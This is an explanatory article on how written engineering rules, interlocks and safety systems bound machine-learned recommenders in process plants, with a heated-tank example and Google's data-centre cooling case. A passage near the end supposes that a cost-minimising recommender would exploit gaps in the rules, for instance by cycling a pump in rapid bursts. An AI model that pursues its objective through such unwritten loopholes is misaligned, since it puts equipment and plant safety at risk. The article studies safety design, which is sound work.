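# Written safety rules over machine-learned recommendations in industrial process control

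## How a plant is controlled and where learned recommendations enter

Industrial process control keeps temperatures, pressures, levels and flows in a plant close to chosen values, mostly automatically. The controllers usually follow fixed calculations that engineers select and adjust in advance. Some plants have added a learned recommender, a model trained on plant or simulator data that proposes process settings, usually to save energy or raise output. These plants keep a rule layer between the recommender and the equipment, a set of engineer-written checks that accept, change or reject each recommendation before it takes effect.

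### The layers of control on a heated tank

An imaginary water tank can show where each part sits. Water at 20 °C enters through an inlet valve, an electric heater with a maximum power of 250 kilowatts (kW) warms it, and a pump sends 1 kilogram of hot water per second to the next stage of the plant. The tank holds 200 litres when the water is at its usual depth of 1 metre.

One sensor measures the water's level and another its temperature. Each measurement has a setpoint, the target value that a controller is meant to maintain, which here is 1 metre for the level and 70 °C for the temperature. *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), a primer from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), divides a control loop into an instrument that measures, a controller that compares the measurement with the setpoint and computes a correction, and an actuator, often a valve, that makes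 the correction. The level loop opens the inlet valve when the water drops. The temperature loop raises the heater's power when the water cools. These loops make up basic control and act within seconds.

Most controllers use PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, which adds together a term proportional to the current gap between setpoint and measurement, one for the gap accumulated over time, and one for how fast the gap is changing. In a water tank heated to 70 °C, the proportional term adds power when the water is too cold, the integral term removes the small error that would otherwise remain, and the derivative term damps the approach to 70 °C.

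The 70 °C setpoint is chosen by a person or a program in the supervisory control layer, which typically updates setpoints every few minutes. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) explains why this layer needs to be slower than the loops below it. A simple loop covers a fraction 1 − e^(−t/τ) of the distance to a new setpoint in time t, where τ is the loop's time constant. If τ is one minute for the tank's temperature loop, the water has made 63% of the change after one minute and 98.2% after four. A supervisory layer that moves the setpoint sooner is reacting to a temperature that is still changing. Skogestad's rule of thumb is that each layer should be at least four times slower than the layer below it, and preferably ten times slower. At a ratio of about three or less, the two layers begin to interfere with each other and oscillate.

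In some plants, an optimisation layer above supervisory control uses prices and a plant model to recalculate the most profitable operating point. Himmel, Matschek and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes*, say it does this at intervals of hours to a few days. According to Skogestad, most plants don't have an automatic optimisation layer, so people optimise the economics by hand or build this into the supervisory layer.

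The best-known tool for supervisory control is model predictive control (MPC). At every step, an MPC program uses a model of the process to predict what a series of future moves would do over some horizon. It picks the series with the lowest cost, applies only the first move, takes new measurements and starts again. In the usual form the cost is

$$J=\sum_k (y_k-y_s)^T Q\,(y_k-y_s)+\Delta u_k^T R\,\Delta u_k$$

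where y is the predicted measurement, y_s its setpoint and Δu the size of each move, while the weights Q and R settle how much a deviation matters against a restless actuator. The search also respects limits. Heating a flow of m kilograms per second from 20 °C to T takes about 4.2 × m × (T − 20) kW, so the tank needs 210 kW at its normal settings, and an MPC program can rule out any plan that asks for more than 250. All this rests on the model. If part of the heating element has burned out since the engineers fitted it, the program will plan with power that the tank does not have; *In-Situ Model Validation for Continuous Processes Using In-Network Computing* (2025) makes regular checks of the model a condition of good MPC for this reason.

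Many plants use simpler elements, such as limiters, which keep a signal inside a range, and selectors, which pass on the lower or higher of two signals. For example, one controller can compute heater power from the water temperature while another computes it from the heating element's temperature, and a selector passes on the lower value. Skogestad regards such elements as still the main tool of advanced control outside refining and petrochemicals. A rule layer consists largely of the same elements.

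Protection is separate from control. Suppose the inlet valve sticks shut while the pump keeps running. The level falls half a centimetre per second, and after 40 seconds, at 80 centimetres, an alarm sounds. The alarm only alerts the operator, who must then act. In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the operator's response is part of the protective function, and people often need several minutes to respond, but this tank allows only one.

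At 50 centimetres an interlock cuts the heater's power. An interlock is fixed logic that blocks an action or shuts equipment down when a measurement crosses a limit, and it responds in seconds or less. (In its guidance on control systems, HSE keeps the word for logic that blocks a hazardous action, such as switching on the heater in a half-empty tank, and calls an automatic shutdown a trip. Plant engineers often use "interlock" for both.)

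The safety instrumented system sits beneath that. It has separate sensors, logic and valves that bring the plant to a safe state, and it is built to a stated reliability. HSE's *Functional safety* describes the same chain, from sensors through logic to the final elements that move. On the tank it would be another level sensor, its own relay and a breaker that disconnects the heater when the water falls to 40 centimetres, 20 seconds before the element is uncovered. It too acts in seconds, though it may go years without being needed. The system is separate because, if the ordinary level sensor jams at 1 metre, the level controller does nothing, and neither does any alarm or interlock that shares the sensor. HSE therefore wants protective systems to be sufficiently independent of the control system, including in their power supplies, wiring routes and maintenance procedures.

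### How a recommender learns, and who applies its advice

A learned recommender usually takes over part of the supervisory job. In the simplest arrangement, engineers fit a model to the plant's historical records so that it predicts, say, the tank's electricity use from the setpoints, the feed temperature and the demand for hot water. A search program then looks for the setpoints with the lowest predicted use. The model can learn only from conditions the records cover, so if operators have always held the tank between 65 and 72 °C, it has almost no data to support a prediction for 85 °C. Old records may also no longer describe the plant, and Himmel and colleagues cite design changes, fouling and ageing equipment as reasons. A simulator can supply data for conditions that never occurred, but the model will also learn the simulator's errors.

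In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, receiving a score for each action and gradually shifting towards actions that score well over time. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, give the example of a process whose state is a temperature and a concentration. If the program chooses a high flow of coolant, the temperature drops from medium to low nine times out of ten, and otherwise a disturbance leaves it unchanged. Each step carries a penalty for missing the target or using energy. A rule that assigns an action to every state is called a policy, and training searches for the one with the lowest expected total penalty. Unlike a fixed sequence of moves, a policy can respond to whatever state the process reaches.

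One common training formulation requires a policy to respect a limit only on average over many runs. Bloor and colleagues call this typically insufficient for most engineering systems. In the tank, for example, water that averages 75 °C may spend half its time above that temperature.

To avoid early mistakes on a live heater, engineers first train the policy on a model and then let it adapt to the real process. Bloor and colleagues report that, in work on bioprocesses, this two-stage method outperformed a nonlinear form of MPC because it coped better with uncertainty and an inaccurate model. *"Reinforcement Learning" Fuels the Rise of Adaptive Controllers* (2026), an article in the trade magazine Electronic Design, gives the usual industrial order as offline training in a digital twin (a simulation of the particular plant), extensive validation, limited online learning, and continuous monitoring.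 A language model can also take sensor readings as text and recommend a setpoint.

Few practitioners expect machine learning to replace the control layers beneath it. In *A practitioner's assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for industrial process control applications* (2023), Badgwell and Bartusiak assessed reinforcement learning with neural networks against a list of requirements for industrial controllers, including consistent behaviour, stability, and no lasting offset from the setpoint. They judged it unlikely to replace PID or MPC, but saw more promise in using it to tune existing controllers, advise operators during upsets, and handle plant-wide disturbances such as weather. According to Electronic Design, letting a learning program drive actuators directly is rarely acceptable where safety is critical.

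The next step for a recommendation depends on the mode. In advisory mode, the recommender shows its proposal and a human operator decides whether to apply it. For example, the tank's operator reads "72 °C" on a screen and chooses whether to enter it. Rejecting or replacing the proposal is called an override. In direct control, accepted recommendations take effect without a human applying each one. The tank's temperature setpoint changes to 72 °C, and the operator may notice some minutes later.

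Official advice tends to favour human review. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025), from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, suggests feeding passive recommendations into a plant's existing procedure for approving changes. It urges caution with systems that influence control directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants. A language model could still propose a setpoint under this advice, provided something else decides whether the setpoint is safe.

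### What the rule layer does with a proposal

The rule layer sits between the recommender and basic control and is the last check on a recommendation. The interlocks and safety instrumented system beneath it respond to the state of the plant, regardless of where the setpoint came from. By the time one of them acts, the water is already too hot or too low and production has probably stopped.

Most of the checks are simple comparisons, although some researchers derive theirs from a plant model, with a mathematical guarantee. The checks start from the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the plant is allowed to run. In the tank example, the envelope is a temperature setpoint between 60 and 75 °C and a product flow of up to 2 kilograms per second. Another rule might require every reading used for a proposal to be less than a minute old. The rule layer can respond to a proposal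 in four ways.

It can accept the recommendation. For example, if the setpoint is 70 °C, the recommender proposes 72 °C, and the readings are fresh, 72 °C goes to the temperature controller unchanged.

A written rule can clip a proposed setting to a limit. If the recommender proposes 79 °C and the limit is 75 °C, the controller receives 75 °C. Engineers set such a limit some way inside the true one because the temperature fluctuates around its setpoint. If downstream equipment can withstand at most 80 °C, a setpoint of 80 °C would repeatedly push the water above that. Skogestad calls this margin a backoff. Clipping can also produce a combination of settings that nobody proposed. Suppose the recommender proposes 50 °C at 1.8 kilograms per second, which takes about 227 kW. A rule that raises the temperature to the 60 °C minimum but leaves the flow unchanged increases the heat demand to 302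 kW. Both settings are now within their individual ranges, but the heater cannot deliver them together. Preventing this requires a rule on the combination, in this case a limit on heat demand.

The rule layer can replace the proposal with a stored safe value. If the meter that measures demand for hot water has frozen, even a modest proposal of 71 °C is based on false information, so the rule layer discards it and sends 65 °C. That value is safe under the conditions the engineers assumed when they stored it, but the heater can hold 65 °C only up to a flow of about 1.3 kilograms per second.

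It can also hand control to the fallback controller, the older, trusted controller used when the recommender is rejected or switched off. Replacement affects a single proposal, and the recommender makes another a few minutes later. After a handover, the recommender stays out of the loop until someone restores it or a written condition for its return is met. On the tank, three discarded proposals in a row might return the plant to its old timetable of 70 °C by day and 65 °C at night, preferably in small steps from the current setpoint to avoid a sudden change in heating. *Development and Experimental Evaluation of Grey-Box Models* (2019) describes this arrangement for a small energy plant, in which a conventional rule-based controller can run everything alone if the optimising layer above it fails. The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC also calls for a way to return every process that uses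 AI to traditional automation or manual operation.

A rule layer can make two kinds of error. In a false block, it rejects a safe recommendation, which wastes energy or reduces output. In a missed hazard, it accepts a dangerous one. Suppose deposits on the temperature sensor make it read 10 °C low while the product flow is 0.9 kilograms per second. A proposed setpoint of 75 °C passes every check, but the water settles at 85 °C because the sensor then reads 75 °C. Holding that temperature takes about 246 kW, which is just within the heater's power. Checks that rely on that sensor's reading cannot reveal the fault, so the plant depends on the independent sensors further down.

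### From expert systems to learned recommenders

Process control developed around 1920, when continuous plants became too large to run with one operator at each valve. According to Skogestad, the first general-purpose PID controller came on the market in 1939, and limiters, selectors and logic blocks were standard equipment by the 1960s.

In the 1980s engineers tried to capture the skill of good operators in expert systems, programs that work through long lists of if-then rules. Cement kilns were an early application because they are hard to model and easier to run by experience. Industrial groups developed model predictive control (MPC) in the 1970s. It was common in refining and petrochemicals by the end of the 1980s, but it spread through other process industries more slowly than its academic supporters had expected. Most learned recommenders date from the past decade, after researchers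 devised reinforcement learning algorithms for continuous quantities such as flows and temperatures.

Written rules are thus in use again, but for a different purpose. An expert system used rules to choose a good action in every situation, so the list grew with each new combination of feed, demand and equipment condition. A rule layer uses them only to reject bad actions. One rule is enough to refuse any temperature above 75 °C for the tank, whereas choosing the best temperature at every hour of the year might take hundreds.

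## Why plants keep written rules

A rule layer takes engineers' time to write and maintain, and each false block loses some of the saving the recommender could have made. Plants keep the rules anyway for several reasons. People can review rules line by line and can write them for dangers that never appear in a plant's records. Retraining the model does not change the rules, and a named person can answer for them. Plants also expect to keep their existing safety approvals, because the underlying safety equipment has not changed. These reasons differ in strength, and the one about approvals holds only under certain conditions.

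### What a person can check

An operator and an inspector can each compare the rule "Reject any temperature setpoint above 75 °C" with the equipment's rating and agree on whether it is right. A neural network that proposes 72 °C has no comparable rule for them to read, because its behaviour comes from thousands or millions of fitted numbers. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), states that it is hard to explain why a learned function behaves as it does and hard to guarantee its performance. Software that explains a model's decisions may help, but the cybersecurity agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC call it an open question whether such tools are adequate for industrial plants.

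Someone who reviews rules line by line can miss rules that are each correct but together produce a bad result, as happened when clipping only the water tank's temperature setpoint overloaded its heater. A layer with 20 limits contains 190 pairs of limits, and a reviewer who checks one line at a time examines none of those pairs. Review works best on a short list of rules, with separate tests for how they combine.

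A stronger reason is that dangerous states are rare, and a model learns only from the conditions in its records. According to ISO/IEC, further training on everyday observations can even shift it away from rare but real conditions. Ten years of hourly readings from the tank make about 87,600 rows, and perhaps none of them shows the heating element uncovered, because the interlock has always acted first. An engineer knows without an example that an element heating air instead of water will burn out.

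One remedy is to add rare, high-impact events to the data in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency, as the body of TR 5469 suggests (ISO/IEC, 2024). But engineers must first list those events, which takes the same knowledge as writing the rules. The argument for written rules therefore covers only the hazards that engineers have foreseen. If a hazard is missing from both the records and the engineers' list, neither the rules nor the model will account for it.

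Simple rules also cannot reliably detect when a model is operating in conditions missing from its training data. Suppose the tank records used for training include cold feed water and high flows, but never both at once. A range check on each reading would still pass the combination. ISO/IEC consider simple limits on inputs unlikely to reveal such gaps, particularly when there are many measurements. Checking the model's proposed setpoint works better, because 90 °C is unacceptable whether or not the readings that led to it resemble the training data.

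After retraining, a model may respond differently in April than it did in March to identical readings. According to ISO/IEC, continuous learning undermines earlier verification because the model's behaviour drifts from what engineers tested. The 75 °C rule gives the same answer in both months. A plant can avoid most of this problem by freezing its model, but a frozen model loses accuracy as the plant changes, and written rules need upkeep for the same reason.

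Retraining the model can change the overall risk even if the written rules stay the same. If retraining raises the number of hazardous proposals from one a year to ten, and the rules miss the same fraction as before, ten times as many get through.

### Independent protection layers

Process engineers have a formal method for estimating how much a safeguard reduces risk. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, they estimate how often a dangerous sequence of events will start and how rare the final accident has to be. They then divide the necessary reduction in frequency among independent protection layers, each of which can stop the sequence by itself, regardless of what started it and whether the other layers worked.

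Ed Marszal, president of the process-safety consultancy Kenexis, explains the standard clause by clause in a company podcast. He has contributed since 1994 to ISA 84, an industry committee that helps develop the standard. Marszal describes the standard's "onion diagram", which has the process at its centre. The first layer around it is control and monitoring. The next is prevention, which includes relief valves, alarms that call for an operator's action, and safety instrumented systems. The layer after that is mitigation, such as water sprays that limit a fire. The outer layers are the emergency services of the plant and the surrounding community.

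A plant can claim credit for a safeguard in this analysis only if the safeguard suits the particular event and is independent of both the cause and the other layers. The plant must also test it, document it, protect it from tampering and control changes to it. If a night-shift engineer can raise a rule's limit from 75 to 78 °C without leaving a record, the plant has no basis for claiming credit for that rule, even if it meets every other condition.

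However well a plant maintains its rule layer, clause 9.3.2 of IEC 61511 allows a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for a protective function in the ordinary control system, which runs the plant from day to day. The analysis must therefore assume that the function fails at least once in every ten times the plant needs it. This limit reflects the fact that companies do not have to design the ordinary control system to the standard's requirements.

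Marszal's typical example closely resembles a rule layer. In a fired heater, a liquid flows through tubes inside a firebox. If the flow stops, the tubes overheat and can burst, which in some refinery units would release flammable and toxic gas at more than 1,000 pounds per square inch. A safety instrumented system will shut off the fuel, but operators then have to purge the firebox and relight it, and they may also have to restart a reactor or a distillation column. Some companies therefore delay that shutdown and add a rule to the ordinary control system that turns the fuel valve down to a very low flame when flow drops. This keeps the heater lit until the flow returns, without damaging the tubes. A company may claim a factor of 10 for this rule if its equipment and testing support the figure.

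#### A worked calculation

Suppose a recommender makes one hazardous recommendation a year in a plant where events unfold slowly enough for an operator to respond to an alarm. The rule layer fails to stop such a recommendation 1 time in 10, the alarm response fails 1 time in 10, and the shutdown function fails 1 time in 100. These numbers are illustrative. If the three layers fail independently, the expected frequency of accidents is

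$$f = 1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0001 \text{ per year}$$

or one in 10,000 years. A company running 100 such plants would expect about one accident a century. The shutdown function provides a factor of 100 of this protection and the rule layer a factor of 10, so even a good rule layer does the smaller part of the work. The result changes quickly with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Calculation | Accident frequency |
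|---|---|---|
| All three layers are independent | 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Rule layer and alarm share a failed sensor | 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 per year |
| The failed sensor also caused the hazardous recommendation | 1 × 0.01 | 1 in 100 per year |
| Layers are independent, but there are ten hazardous recommendations a year | 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 per year |

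Multiplying the failure rates is correct only if one layer's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. If the rule layer and the alarm read the same temperature sensor, both miss the danger when it sticks at 70 °C, so the engineer can count only one of them.

The true figure depends on how often the sensor is to blame. Let s be the chance that the shared sensor has failed and r the chance that a layer fails for some other reason. Both layers then fail together with probability

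$$s + (1-s)\,r^2$$

Suppose each layer still fails 1 time in 10 overall. If s is 0.05, r and the joint failure rate are both about 0.053, which gives an accident roughly every 1,900 years. If s is only 0.01, the interval is about 5,500 years, so even a good shared sensor nearly doubles the accident rate compared with independent layers. Dropping one credit is cruder, but it doesn't require knowing s.

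Kenexis also stress that a safeguard gets no credit if the failure of its own components started the event. This explains the table's third case, where the water tank's fouled temperature sensor started the event and only the shutdown function, which has a separate sensor, would get credit.

IEC 61511 also limits how many items in one accident sequence may pass through the ordinary control system. The committee settled on two, which can include the starting event, although a strict view of independence would allow only one. In the fired heater, a faulty flow controller, an alarm displayed through the control system and the low-flame rule make three. A learned recommender that runs in the ordinary control system also exceeds the limit, because its hazardous proposal, the rule layer and the alarm are three items. One of the two safeguards therefore loses its credit, even if each has its own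 sensor. A separate alarm panel would restore the credit. Engineers might also argue that a recommender on its own server is outside the control system, although its setpoints still reach the equipment through that system.

The total reduction in the first case is 10 × 10 × 100, or 10,000. A separate clause of the standard covers cases that need a factor of 10,000 or more. Kenexis notes that this clause applies whether the plant plans to achieve the reduction with one safety system, with several, or with the help of interlocks in the ordinary control system.

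#### When the layers failed together

The explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005 shows how the multiplication goes wrong, although it involved no machine learning. According to *Buncefield*, the official account by the COMAH Competent Authority, Britain's regulator for major accident hazards, petrol was flowing into a tank when the level gauge froze at 3.05 in the morning. Three alarms set at successively higher levels all depended on that gauge, so none sounded, and they should count as one layer in the calculation.

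The tank also had an independent high-level switch that should have closed the inlet valves, but it failed for a different reason. The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the installers mistook the padlock for an anti-tamper device and left it off. Without it, the lever could stay in or fall into the inoperable position after periodic tests. Petrol began spilling from the roof at 5.37, and the vapour exploded shortly after 6 o'clock, injuring more than 40 people.

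Buncefield is also relevant to the argument that someone must answer for the limits. HSE's *Buncefield response* records convictions against five companies and almost £10 million in fines and costs. Investigators could trace who had designed, supplied, installed and operated the switch. A written limit in a rule layer can be traced in the same way if its author, date and reason are recorded. When a learned model tends to stay below 75 °C, no one has written that limit, and the model's developer, the people who supplied the data and the company that integrated the model can each blame the others.

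CISA and ASD's ACSC say that "humans are responsible for functional safety". They advise plants to agree on each supplier's duties in advance and to log a model's decisions under an identity distinct from any person or other machine. But clear responsibility helps most after an accident. Buncefield's switch had a designer, an installer and an operator, who between them left it disabled. The gauge had been sticking intermittently since August, and neither the site's managers nor its maintenance contractor had responded effectively. Giving each limit an owner prevents accidents only if the owner has the time and authority to test it.

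### Conventional supervision in the safety standards

IEC 61511 sets how much credit a rule layer can have, but it was not written with learned recommenders in mind. Some functional-safety standards forbid AI outright, and others do not cover it. ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies learned components, beginning with what they do. At usage level A, the component is part of the safety system, for instance deciding when the tank's breaker opens. At level B, engineers use it only while developing the safety system. At level C, it sits outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety system has to act. At level D, it has no effect on the safety function because it is kept separate and its behaviour is controlled.

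A second scale classifies the technology. Class I components can meet existing safety standards, class II components can meet them with additional methods, and class III components have no adequate methods yet. Deep neural networks usually belong to class II or III. At level D, however, existing risk-reduction methods suffice for every class, and the model may continue learning while in use. At the other levels, learning must stop before the system goes into service.

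The claim that existing safety approvals stay intact is sound at level D, but a recommender that can choose the plant's operating conditions will often be at level C, because those conditions affect how often the safety system acts and how much time it has to respond.

The water tank shows how this can happen without breaking a rule. Suppose the recommender moves the tank from 70 °C at 1 kilogram per second to 60 °C at 1.4. The heater can deliver the 235 kW this needs, and both settings are inside the operating envelope. But if the inlet valve sticks shut, the water level falls 0.7 centimetres per second instead of 0.5, which cuts the time between the low-level alarm and the interlock from 60 seconds to 43. The alarm and the interlock haven't changed, but an approval based on the operator having a minute to respond no longer describes the plant. To keep its approvals, a plant has to check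 that every recommendation its rules permit is also consistent with the assumptions behind the safety functions.

ISO/IEC prefer a sound arrangement of components to relying on a better model alone. Their report describes three arrangements, which a plant can combine. A conventional back-up controller can take over when a monitor detects unsafe behaviour, a supervisor can confine the model to a safe set of actions, or several different models can vote. Rule layers mostly use the first two. The monitor must trigger the switch to the back-up while the plant can still reach a safe state, given its inertia. Where engineers cannot build a reliable test for a learned component, ISO/IEC suggest redesigning the system to move the component outside the safety function, to level C.

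TR 5469 sets no requirements, but its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, will. Part 1 contains requirements, including some for conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body. Part 2 gives guidance on the same arrangement, according to BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from the British standards body. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, with further stages to pass before publication. TR 5469 builds on the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard behind IEC 61511, and IEC has been revising IEC 61508.

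### Government guidance and European law

CISA and ASD's ACSC published their guidance on 3 December 2025 with the backing of nine agencies in seven countries. The guidance is voluntary, and because it gives no failure rates, it cannot replace a calculation like the one above. It provides a table of ten risks, each with possible consequences for a plant and pointers to countermeasures.

In the table's entry on reliability, the agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions. They say that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and that it can fabricate plausible but false information, but they cite no trials to support this.

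Other entries cover models that lose accuracy as production changes, attackers who manipulate a model to get past safeguards, and operators who lose their manual skills. Two others also apply to rule layers. False alarms distract operators and can lead to further errors, so a rule layer that announces every false block may do harm. Added complexity makes faults harder to trace, and a recommender with a rule layer and a fallback controller has more parts than the control system it was added to.

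CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to ensure that an AI system can fail without disrupting critical operations. Staff should add the new ways the system can fail, and instructions for bypassing or replacing it, to their existing safety and emergency procedures. On the tank, for instance, a crashed recommender might leave the last setpoint in place. This is harmless while demand is steady but less safe when demand changes overnight, so the procedure should give a time after which the old timetable resumes. The agencies also recommend defining thresholds for returning to conventional control when a model's performance or safety deteriorates. They expect plants to move, with experience, from fixed limits towards software that detects subtler anomalies, which suggests that they do not regard simple written limits as the final form of protection.

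A learned component may count as a safety component under the EU's AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, revised the definition of that term. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Lawmakers specified that performance optimisation alone is not a safety function. A recommender that only saves energy therefore does not meet the first test, but *Digital Omnibus AI*, an explanation of the changes by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out that it can still qualify under the second. A plant whose rules and interlocks stop bad proposals from causing harm seems to have a better case that its recommender meets neither test, although the definition does not specify how much protection is enough.

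The AI Act's main obligations for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in its Annex III, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. They apply from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. The European Union has exempted machinery from most of the Act's direct requirements and instructed the European Commission to add equivalent ones to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety body, expects the practical effect to depend on what the Commission writes.

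### What the rules cost

Critics of rule layers reasonably object that the rules are incomplete, because engineers cannot list every danger. The rules also tend to set limits around the way the plant has always run, which preserves old habits. And since a learned recommender is useful because it finds settings that people had not tried, a layer that rejects unfamiliar settings removes that benefit.

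The usual reply is that a rule layer only has to bound the optimum, without finding it. If the cheapest safe temperature for the tank varies between 62 and 73 °C over the day, a limit of 75 °C does not raise costs. Engineers could set that limit without knowing the optimum at any given hour, because they only needed to know that anything above 75 °C was unacceptable. This is a good answer when a limit follows from the equipment and the best settings are well inside it.

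A written rule fails when the optimum is outside its limit. Suppose the tank's minimum of 60 °C was set for a downstream heat exchanger that the plant has since replaced, and 57 °C would now be enough. At 1 kilogram per second, the old limit requires about 13 kW, or 8%, more heat than necessary, which is about 110 megawatt-hours over a year of continuous running. The recommender may propose 57 °C every few minutes, and the rule layer will reject it every time. If the engineers recorded why they chose 60 °C, someone can see that the reason no longer applies. Without that record, the limit looks the same as one that still protects the equipment.

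Limits can also be too tight. ISO/IEC warn that simple limits may constrain a learned component so much that it ends up imitating the limiter, which cancels the benefit of having it. A recommender confined to between 69 and 71 °C will probably stay at 69, and an operator could have entered that number without a model. Engineers running commercial cooling plants have encountered overly tight rules.

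Simple rules can reduce output even when every limit is technically justified. If engineers write separate limits for the tank's temperature and flow, and want every permitted combination to stay within the heater's 250 kW, they must cap the flow at what the heater can handle at the hottest setting. At 75 °C, that is 1.08 kilograms per second. At 60 °C, the heater could handle 1.49 kilograms per second, so the separate limits give up more than a quarter of the available flow. A single rule on heat demand would allow all of it but is a little harder to review, and the plant has to decide whether the extra output is worth that.

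When past inputs have lasting effects on a process, a limit on each proposal may not bound the danger. In some chemical reactors, ingredients accumulate when the mixture is too cold to react quickly. Each proposed feed rate can be acceptable by itself, but after an hour the reactor may hold enough unreacted material to overwhelm its cooling once the reaction speeds up. ISO/IEC consider limits based only on the current input usually unsuitable for such systems. The rule must account for what is already in the reactor and how fast the plant can remove the heat. This requires a model of the process, which brings back some of the difficulty that written rules were supposed to avoid.

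The reply about bounding the optimum also fails to address missing rules, which are a more serious problem with a learned recommender. Operators usually avoid unfamiliar conditions, so a gap in the written rules may go unnoticed for years. A program that searches for the lowest cost will not avoid those conditions unless someone designs it to. If running the tank's pump in rapid bursts would save electricity and no rule limits how often the pump starts, the program may well recommend doing so.

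## Cooling plants in Google's data centres and at two Trane sites

Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind applied a learned recommender to the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, first for advice and later for direct control. DeepMind then adapted the method for two other sites with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems. The Trane project is more informative about rule layers because its engineers described the limits in them and how some of those limits went wrong.

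A large cooling plant pumps chilled water around a building to absorb heat. A chiller, a large refrigeration machine, moves this heat into a second loop of water, which carries it to cooling towers outdoors. There, some of the water evaporates and cools the rest. Supervisory control decides how many chillers, towers and pumps to run, and at what temperatures and flows. These choices interact. For example, cooling the tower water further takes more fan power but reduces the power the chillers need, and the most efficient balance changes with the weather and the amount of heat.

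### Google's move from advice to direct control

Google originally did not want a model to control its cooling plants directly. In *Google Using Machine Learning to Boost Data Center Efficiency*, a Data Center Knowledge article about an earlier tool, Joe Kava, the head of Google's data centres, said that engineers should still review the tool's recommendations.

The 2016 system kept that arrangement. Engineers trained a group of neural networks on records from thousands of sensors to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use (Google, 2016). Two more groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check whether a recommended action would take the data centre outside its operating limits. Because this check relied on learned forecasts, a wrong forecast could let through an action that breached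 the fixed limits.

In a live test, cooling energy fell by up to 40%. Google reported a 15% fall in overhead, the energy that does not go to the computers. These figures imply that cooling made up about 0.15 / 0.40, or 37.5%, of the overhead. If PUE starts at 1.12, a 15% cut in overhead lowers it to about 1.10. A graph from DeepMind (2016) shows PUE dropping when engineers switched the system on and rising when they switched it off. This is good evidence of an effect, but the graph covers only one typical day of testing. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes later criticism that the 40% claim lacked peer review and reproducibility. It treats a 17.9% cost reduction, which Google achieved with model predictive control, as better documented.

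Jim Gao, who led the project, describes the pilot in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*. Gao and the operators at a data centre in Iowa thought the recommendations had to be wrong, but tried them anyway. According to Gao, the system kept to the plant's existing limits on temperatures, pump speeds and how quickly a chiller could start and stop. If so, the savings did not require going beyond those limits, as defenders of written limits would expect. However, Gao now sells similar software and was recalling events from years earlier.

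Operators learned some new practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But Gao says they grew tired of checking their email every 15 minutes and entering the recommended settings by hand. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that operators asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work.

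In the direct-control system that followed, a program in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. Of the combinations that satisfy its safety limits, the program sends the data centre the one with the lowest predicted energy use. The local control system checks those actions against its own limits before carrying them out.

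Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. Two apply before an action reaches the equipment. The program drops actions in which it has low confidence, and the chosen action must pass both the operators' limits in the cloud and the local limits on site. A third keeps the cloud program and the plant in constant communication. The other five deal with trouble during operation. The system monitors itself for broken limits, switches automatically to a neutral state if it breaks one, and does so smoothly to avoid sudden changes. The site's older rules serve as the fallback controller, and operators can override the recommender at any time.

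The double check helps most when a mistake is in only one place. If someone loads an outdated limit into the cloud program, the local system can still stop the resulting action. The second check adds little if both lists contain the same mistake or depend on the same faulty sensor, just as two protection layers that share a sensor count as one. Gamble and Gao don't report the limits or how many actions each check rejected, so readers can't estimate how many safe actions the checks blocked or how many hazards they missed.

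Google also confined the recommender to a narrower operating range, accepting smaller savings in return for safety and reliability, and planned to widen it as the technology matured. The plants used 12% less energy per unit of cooling at launch than before, and around 30% less nine months later. A plant that had needed 0.60 kW of electricity per ton of cooling (a ton is about 3.5 kW of heat) would have needed 0.53 kW at launch and 0.42 kW nine months later. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, said the system had learned to use winter weather to make colder water than usual.

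Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. But they compare the plants with the same plants' past performance, so weather or other upgrades could explain part of the improvement. The 30% average is also hard to compare with the "up to 40%" of 2016, which came from a small pilot with different limits, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how much the narrower envelope reduced the savings.

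Little public information has appeared since 2018. The Star's *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners* (2022) reported that DeepMind's algorithms were still adjusting Google's data centres and that Google had begun to offer cloud customers a similar service. *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, Google's current page on its data centres, gives an average PUE of 1.09 for 2025 but does not mention AI control of cooling. At that level, a 15% cut in overhead would lower the ratio by only about 0.014, so it is hard to tell from the average whether the system still saves energy.

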